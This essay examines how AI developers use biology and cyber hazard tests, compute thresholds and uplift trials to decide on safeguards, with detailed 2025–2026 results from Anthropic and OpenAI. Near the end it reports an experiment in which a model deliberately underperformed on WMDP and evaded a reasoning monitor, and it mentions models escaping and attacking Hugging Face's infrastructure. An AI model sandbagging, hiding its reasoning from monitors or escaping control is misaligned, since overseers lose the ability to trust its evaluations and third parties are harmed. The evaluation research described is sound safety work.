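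In this example, a scatter of 0.48 means that when the predicted score is within about eight points of the cut-off, the test result has at least a 5% chance of falling on the other side, which could change a decision. Frontier developers will often be in this range, because they set cut-offs with their next few models in mind. Their models also differ less in general capability than the whole sample does, which weakens the correlation. If their general capability varied half as much, the unpredictable 4.8 points would be about three-quarters of the standard deviation of hazard scores instead of half.

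Some of the scatter is noise from the choice of questions, but WMDP's biology section is long enough that removing this noise would reduce the scatter only from 4.8 points to about 4.6. Weak prompting or a model's skill at multiple-choice questions could explain more of it. If most of the scatter came from sources like these, critics would be right that the test adds little, even though its correlation with general capability is well below 1.

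The calculation favors the critics by assuming that the developer already knows how hazard scores rise with general capability. That knowledge comes from running hazard tests on earlier models, and someone has to keep running them to learn whether the relationship still holds.

### Training compute as the trigger

If hazard test scores could be predicted well enough, a developer or regulator could skip the test and use an easier measure. The obvious candidate is training compute, which tracked WMDP biology scores slightly more closely than general capability did in the chat models Ren and colleagues tested.

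Several laws use training compute as a threshold. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, while the European Union's threshold is 10²⁵. In California, the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training, and most of the duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, also used 10²⁶ for some obligations. The Trump administration's order on voluntary regulation of frontier models gives no figure and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The White House is not making public its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities, according to Hiscott,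 Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

In California and the European Union, compute determines which developers must assess their models, but it does not replace the assessment. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, large developers above California's compute threshold still need a safety framework with its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU also requires providers to evaluate their models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using compute this way. It describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, less closely tied to risk than capability is, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

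Compute has advantages as a first filter. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws rely on it mainly because it gives regulators an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. The figure does not depend on how skilfully anyone prompts the model, and a model cannot reduce it by underperforming.

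#### Danger can change while compute stays the same

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement fell to a third of its previous level every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take only 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below the threshold in the three American states and barely above the European one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) includes "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for gains in efficiency, among the alternatives to a raw count. But researchers have to measure capability to estimate those gains, which removes much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

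Anthropic's recent models already show this problem. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released this year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected AI's growing role in research to speed it up. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, also reports his view that reliance on the 10²⁶ line had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes that incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

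Further training can add dangerous knowledge with very little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of virology takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens), or 0.0006% of 10²⁶. The model might become much better at virology while its total training compute hardly changed. Filtering the same material out of the original training data could make a model less dangerous, again with almost no effect on the total.

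A model that can search the literature, operate biological design software or work on one problem for hours may be more dangerous than the same model answering from memory, but its training compute is the same. Peppin and colleagues also point out that specialised biological models need far less compute than general ones, so they fall below any threshold set for general models. Biden's order had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Peppin and colleagues note that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data.

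#### Where to set the filter

Some policymakers saw these weaknesses early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by an expert group convened in California, concluded that focusing purely on compute was not the best way to decide which companies to regulate, according to the news story *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. The law that California passed three months later kept the compute threshold. However, the legislature added a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

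Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He says the new threshold would be about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But Anthropic's proposed framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and these conditions would exempt most small companies.

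Sacks's figure for the training compute of leading models is more than ten times what McCandlish says most of this year's Claude models used. Both could be right, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The main laboratories keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot check, and mainly the developer can measure compute easily.

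A threshold that only triggers testing can err on the low side, because a false alarm leads only to a round of tests. If crossing it automatically required the strongest safeguards, a low threshold would impose them on many harmless models and a high one would miss dangerous ones. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that 10²⁶ is already too high even for triggering tests.

### A general capability index as the trigger

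A general capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids several of these problems. It is based on models' test results, so a more efficient algorithm or better fine-tuning raises a model's score just as more compute does. Some developers already use general performance as an early filter. Microsoft's framework, for example, uses general benchmarks to help decide which models need closer assessment.

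An index averages over many abilities, so two models with the same score can differ in one dangerous area, as the scatter of 0.48 implies. Claude Mythos Preview's cyber score was about seven months ahead of the trend, and safeguards tied only to a general index might have come too late for such a model. Adding cybersecurity tests to the index would help only a little if dozens of other benchmarks still determined most of the score.

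ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a trigger of this kind. Companies would commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time a model reaches 205 on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra, which ptd names as the strongest public model at the time of a major hack in 2026, scores 169. The post assumes that danger doubles with every five points, and ptd calls this heavily simplified and inaccurate. On that assumption, the 36 points between the two scores multiply danger by about 150. The hack did $3–6 billion of damage by ptd's estimate, so an equivalent attack at 205 would do roughly $440–880 billion, a range that includes the $700 billion ptd gives for the Chernobyl disaster.

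A broad index suits this proposal better than it would suit a decision about biological safeguards, because the proposal commits to general safety work regardless of which danger arrives first. But the choice of 205 depends on the assumed doubling, which the index cannot confirm. To find out how much more dangerous a model at 205 is than one at 169, researchers would have to test what each can help an attacker do.

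## When a correlated test can still serve as a tripwire

A hazard test whose scores closely track general capability can still work as a tripwire, as long as danger also tracks general capability. The test can trigger at the right time even if its results aren't independent of the developer's other evidence.

The defence holds only if danger rises with the score and the cut-off lies near the point where danger changes enough to call for different safeguards. Scores also have to separate the models on either side of the cut-off, and the developer has to get the result early enough to act on it. Most of the evidence on whether real tests meet these conditions comes from biology, where researchers have run trials with people.

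### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 10% of new models are over a capability threshold, and that a test flags 95% of those models and 40% of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model is over the threshold, given its result:

odds after = odds before × P(result | over) / P(result | not over).

The odds before testing are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which gives a probability of 21%. The absence of a flag multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08, which gives a probability of 0.9%.

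The test's value depends on what the developer would do without it. A developer who adds strong safeguards whenever the probability is above 5% would, without a test, add them to every model, because the probability for each is 10%. With the test, it can leave them off the 54.5% of models that get no flag, and only about one in 109 of those will have needed them. A flag raises the probability to 21%, but the developer would have added safeguards at 10% anyway, so the test is useful only for the models it clears.

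As models improve, the test clears fewer of them. Once it flags every new model, a flag no longer changes the odds, and the probability goes back to 10%. The true probability presumably rises with each generation of models, and a developer whose test flags everything has to estimate it some other way.

A second test adds less evidence when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, a model that both flag has a 68% chance of being over the threshold. But if both tests track general capability, they will tend to flag the same harmless but very capable models. In the worst case, the first test has already flagged every harmless model that the second one flags, and the chance is only 46%. Ten correlated tests therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent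 ones, and a developer who has them gains most from adding a test that goes wrong for different reasons. Uplift trials are a good candidate because they measure what people manage to do with a model.

### Whether danger rises with the score

Anthropic ran an uplift trial for its Claude Opus 4 system card in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. All of them still made critical errors.

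Anthropic expresses uplift as a multiple of the control group's score, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53. Opus 4 also scored highest on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Sonnet 4 scored below Sonnet 3.7. The differences between the two Sonnets are small, and the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. With three models, the comparison shows only that the model with the highest test score also gave the most uplift in the trial.

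Later results fit about as loosely. In a virology trial, people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 48.3% for Opus 4.6. But people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6.

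Help with a weapon only leads to harm if someone wants to use the weapon. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers these figures as some reassurance, because they suggest that people with the skill seldom have the motive. The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive. If he is right, capable models would remove a reason attacks are rare, and the past rate of attacks is a poor guide to the future rate.

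Danger could also rise while the score stays the same. Most biological tests concern designing and producing a pathogen, so a model could become much better at planning a release without scoring higher on them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had made enough sarin, a nerve agent, for a much deadlier attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but released it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips.

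### Where on the scale danger begins

Developers often set the cut-off at the level of human experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and Anthropic used that score as its cut-off. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

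The expert average is a natural reference point because a model that matches an expert might be able to stand in for one. But reaching that average isn't the same as crossing Anthropic's threshold, which concerned what someone with a basic technical background could do with the model. That person has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice.

#### Novices answering test questions

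Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured how much of a model's knowledge reaches the person using it in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some to solve with AI and some with only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, typically did one long computing task each. Participants with AI could consult several leading mid-2025 models at once, and the longest problems had a limit of up to 13 hours.

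On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts scored 22.2%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to anything except AI and their colleagues. Across all the tests, AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose about 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the change in odds as being 4.16 times more accurate.

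These results don't justify a cut-off at expert level, even though novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, and the gap varied by test. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3% and the average model 41.1%. A developer therefore can't estimate how novices with AI would score by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's own score.

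The virology figures come from only ten people, all of whom knew when they had access to AI. Some of the 57 participants had experience testing or prompting models, which may have made them better at using AI than a typical novice. None of the participants had to do any hands-on work.

#### Anthropic's cut-offs for its planning trial

Anthropic had also set cut-offs for its trial of written plans. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would mean acceptable risk, and an uplift of at least five times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

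That caution was reasonable because the trial was too small to show whether the true figure was above or below 2.8. Anthropic reports ±13 points for each group. If that is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval around 2.53 runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6.

The upper cut-off is harder to make sense of because it may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was four times. The alternative criterion has the same problem if "raw uplift" means the difference between the groups' scores, since 25% plus 80 points is 105%. Anthropic has not published the rubric or the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the cut-off was reachable or why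 2.8 and five were the right numbers.

#### The laboratory trial

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory study the company ran in 2024 with eight people, some using Claude and some using only the internet. The study found no uplift, but the tasks were basic and everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic then helped fund a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

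*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Between June and August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

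The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without.

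The trials by Anthropic, Zhang and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues all used models from about the same period, so their results are worth comparing.

| What people had to do | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Virology Capabilities Test questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Write a weapons acquisition plan (Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Grow cells in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
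| Complete all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because the measures differ, but the benefit shrinks as the work gets closer to making something. The study by Hong and colleagues is direct evidence about the expert-level cut-off. They chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the leading models had already overtaken the experts, yet novices who used those models did not become much more likely to finish the laboratory work. On this evidence, the 22.1% cut-off is well below the point where a model makes a large difference to a novice in a laboratory.

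How far below is uncertain, because the trial was less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that because only about 6% of each group succeeded, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

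A trial can miss a real effect, so Bayes' rule applies to its results too. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds or had no effect should think tripling about 22% likely after a non-significant result. If the choice were instead between a doubling and no effect, the probability of a doubling would fall only from 50% to about 40%.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which weakens it. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going more than it helped them finish.

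The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on a simpler DNA task than an attacker would face. Other features of the trial may have led it to understate what the models could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

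#### What held the novices back

Many people took the trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people pick up by doing and find hard to put into words. If so, even a perfect score on a written test would be weak evidence of danger.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task and found a different explanation for part of the result. In the first step, which needs no manual skill, participants had to work out which DNA fragments to join and by what method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials as choosing correctly. But many of them had ordered both right and wrong fragments, and their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have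 succeeded at the bench, and 12 did. The success rate at the practical step was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

If the other 31 had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But bad advice clearly took away some participants' chance of finishing. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that newer models also seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences.

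In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak also argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people think. They separate routine skills such as using a pipette, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They say that the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher. But about 94% of participants did not finish the core tasks in eight weeks, though wrong advice explains some of those failures.

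This dispute affects where to set the cut-off. If manual skill is the main obstacle, danger stays low even as scores approach 100%. If knowing what to do is the main obstacle, danger could rise quickly once models stop giving bad advice, and a written test might detect the change.

No trial has yet found the dangerous level, and none may be able to, because making components of a real biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, as the Hindustan Times notes. The best we can say is that the dangerous level for novices working in a laboratory is probably above that of the mid-2025 models. It could be lower for people with more training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the newspaper that people with an advanced degree in biology might gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues did not test anyone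 with such a degree.

### Whether scores still separate models

Anthropic called the Virology Capabilities Test saturated in May 2025, because even the older Sonnet 3.7 had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg disagreed a month later because scores were still far from the maximum, but by "saturated" Anthropic had meant that every new model was above the cut-off.

Both were right, and the distinction affects what a developer can do next. A test on which every model scores 98% is no use at any cut-off, but the Virology Capabilities Test still separates strong models. The Hindustan Times reports that it has 322 questions, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The nine-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is therefore probably more than luck. A developer could move the cut-off from 22% to, say, 70%, and the test would clear models again. But the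 developer would need a reason to believe that models scoring 65% are safe enough. Raising the cut-off only because current models have passed the old one would defeat the purpose of having a trigger.

Anthropic's other biology tests in the same system card show other ways a cut-off can fail. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the need for stronger safeguards and scores above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task, above the upper cut-off, and 72% on the other, between the two cut-offs. Anthropic concluded only that its concern had increased.

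On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, a model had to match or beat experts on 27 to reach the cut-off. Opus 4 did so on 17, one fewer than each of two older Claude models. Scores on this hazard test did not rise with general capability, and the test still cleared all three models. However, Anthropic considers the grading unreliable, and with so few questions a model could gain or lose three by luck.

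The creative biology test had no agreed cut-off, so Anthropic compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7 and took a similar score as weak evidence of safety. Anthropic warns that comparisons like this can miss when a model crosses an important threshold, because each model is only slightly better than the last. Sonnet 3.7 scored 41% on this test, while SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%.

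### Getting the result in time

The main advantage of question-and-answer tests is speed. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the laboratory trial, writes in an essay for METR (2026) that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A developer can run a benchmark in that time. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, after more than a year of work by a team of four, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

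Cost is less of an obstacle. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun on the next model, but Righetti notes that most lose much of their value within months, once models overtake the experts.

Safeguards also take time to build. Righetti thinks the filters developers now use to block requests for help with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build. A trigger that goes off when a model is already dangerous leaves no time for that work. He recommends that companies build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them. Deploying the filters early would also help companies reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions they block.

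An early cut-off is useful because it gives developers time to build safeguards. Claude went from below the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably above it within a year. If the expert average is well below the dangerous level, as the laboratory trial suggests, a developer that began building safeguards when its model reached that score had a head start. But the same cut-off is a poor guide to when those safeguards have to be in force. Developers could use a low cut-off for starting work on safeguards and a higher one for deploying them, but current evidence only helps to place the low one.

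Because trials are slow, Righetti proposes running them on a fixed schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model in between. If a trial showed more danger than the benchmarks suggested, the developer would tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. He accepts that this works only where release is reversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so trial results that arrive six months later come too late.

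### How much to ask of a test

Peppin and colleagues take the most sceptical view of biological testing. In 2024 they found that every published study comparing AI with the internet had shown little or no uplift. OpenAI's study, for example, tested 100 people, half of them biology PhDs, and found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4. Peppin and colleagues also complained that most of the studies had involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic's 2025 trial only partly answers that complaint, because Deloitte, which graded it, had bought Gryphon in 2024.

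The finding about planning is out of date, since people using Opus 4, a newer model, wrote much better plans than the control group. The criticism of method has held up better. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment connecting access to information with the later steps of an attack, and they called for research on the whole chain of steps. Hong and colleagues have since tested a few links in that chain and found a weak benefit in the laboratory, as the sceptics would have predicted.

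Ho and Berg have similar doubts but are less sceptical. In June 2025 they looked for published biological tests from eight AI companies. Four had published none, and in the others' tests they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons. They write that a low score is reassuring but a high one is very ambiguous. They rate the Virology Capabilities Test above WMDP because it targets practical knowledge that someone making a virus would need, whereas WMDP's questions often struck them as more like a science quiz. They thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions with Opus 4 because the danger was still plausible after the tests.

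The two reviews agree about the evidence but differ on who should bear the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues want policy to wait for better-supported accounts of how AI leads to harm. Ho and Berg think plausible danger is enough to justify precautions while the research continues. The probability example shows why both positions are coherent. A 21% chance that a model is over the threshold is poor evidence of danger, but it is far too high for anyone who thinks a missed danger is many times worse than a false alarm.

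SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes the fullest defence of the tests. It places them on the second of four tiers of evidence, above arguments from first principles and below uplift studies in real laboratories. The top tier is actual attacks and near misses, which no one should wait for. SecureBio compares the tests to laboratory experiments on a new drug, which come between a theory of how the drug works and a full clinical trial. It argues that critics who dismiss the tests are demanding evidence that the field can't produce as fast as companies release models.

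SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in their reputation, but it openly acknowledges their faults. Developers may have an incentive to suppress dangerous scores, answers can leak into training data, and a determined user may get more from a model than the testers did. It also says that how scores relate to potential harm is poorly understood. The biggest problem for anyone choosing a cut-off is that scores can rise smoothly while practical usefulness jumps. Coding agents, for example, spread very quickly once they became good enough for real work. If biology has a similar jump, a developer may not know in advance at what score it will happen.

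Ho and Berg suggest that reducing the uncertainty may require harder tests. More difficult questions would separate strong models again but would not show where danger begins. A test made harder by bringing it closer to the real task could show that, because its results could be interpreted on their own. The laboratory trial is the best example so far. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting versions with teams of experts, although such teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

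SecureBio proposes using the expensive trials to look for "correlates of uplift", results on cheap tests that predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. The idea resembles the "correlates of protection" used in vaccine research, measurements such as antibody levels that predict whether a vaccine will prevent disease. The DNA task shows how this might work. Many participants got stuck because they chose the wrong fragments, and a developer can check in minutes whether a new model chooses the right ones.

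To serve as a tripwire, a correlated test needs to be backed by trials of models at more than one level of capability. So far there has been only one large trial, which used mid-2025 models. Active Site scheduled a follow-up for late 2026, but Torres expects models to have improved again by the time Active Site publishes the results.

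## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to decide, without waiting for slow trials, whether a new model had reached a threshold for biological or cyber harm. Critics of the hazard tests would expect the results to have added nothing to what the developers already knew about the models' general progress, while defenders would expect the tests to have given a warning near the dangerous level, early enough to be useful.

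### Biology in 2025

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the biological threshold, but it had improved on some of the tests, and Anthropic expected a later model to come close soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to need practice in running them. The work therefore began because of a trend in the scores, before any model had crossed the threshold.

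The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the biological tests. Some of the outside experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It released the model in May 2025 with filters that block help with biological weapons, a bounty for anyone who found a general way around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights.

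Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time, with only its standard protections. Its tests had shown a gap between the two models, particularly in the areas its policy covers. The tests were most useful for Sonnet 4, because clearing it spared its users the extra filters. Model size alone might have suggested that Opus 4 was more dangerous, but it would not have shown whether Sonnet 4 was also too close to the threshold.

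The tests did not show that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Anthropic said on release that it had not determined whether the model needed the new protections, and that it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI had announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching that level. In July it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer, as High. OpenAI called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help novices that much.

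#### The same question a year later

More than a year of further testing has not settled the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again rates a model High in biology as a precaution, and says laboratory trials may still change that conclusion. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The cut-off for three of them is roughly the 80th percentile of human expert scores, and the cut-off for the tacit knowledge test is the score the experts' most common answers would get.

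| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four as crossed, but one of the three depends entirely on how it treats refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test correctly, or 63.3%. OpenAI's adjusted score of 90% credits it with another 16 that it declined to answer in full. Leaving those 16 out would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the cut-off. But both adjustments involve a guess about questions that the model did not answer. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training, which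 made the model refuse more often, rather than to new biological skill.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix errors in published protocols. If that skill is a prerequisite for coaching a novice, a model that falls short of the cut-off should count as probably below the threshold. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion, which suggests that it does not regard any one of the four skills as strictly necessary. It also thinks two of the three tests on which the cut-off was crossed may be saturated, and is considering retiring them.

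OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, which concerns novel threats, gave quite different results. Astra stayed below the cut-off on all four and was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two of them. For example, in predicting how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, against a cut-off of 0.600. These hazard scores did not simply rise with each new model, and they gave OpenAI a reason not to impose its strictest biological safeguards. That reason depends on the cut-offs being sound, and OpenAI says those for the three newest tests were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

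A low score is also reassuring only if the model tried to answer correctly. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide what it knows, but not that it has ever done so without instructions.

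### The zone of ambiguity

In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained why this uncertainty was a bigger problem than it had expected. The company had wanted its thresholds to force it to build safeguards before it released a model. It had also wanted to use the crossing of a threshold to show other companies and governments evidence of danger and persuade them to act too.

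A hazard test can prompt a developer to add safeguards even if it only fails to rule out danger. Anthropic reports that its biological threshold led it to develop better filters, and that the safeguards were practical to implement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

The second job needs evidence that a model is dangerous, and the tests could not supply it. Anthropic found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Its biology tests left a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its own uncertainty was a weak basis for asking a competitor or a government to bear large costs.

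Ambiguity was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for revising the policy. Another was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussion of safety in the United States had made little progress. The third was that the higher safety levels required protections that one company might be unable to build alone. According to a report Anthropic cited from the research organisation RAND, security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. The revised policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

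Better tests would have addressed only the first of these reasons. Even with proof that a model had crossed a higher threshold, Anthropic would have needed safeguards that it could not build alone.

### Novel weapons in 2026

Anthropic now describes chemical and biological danger with two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-1 closely resembles the threshold that Opus 4 may have reached. By late 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, and the difficult decisions were about CB-2.

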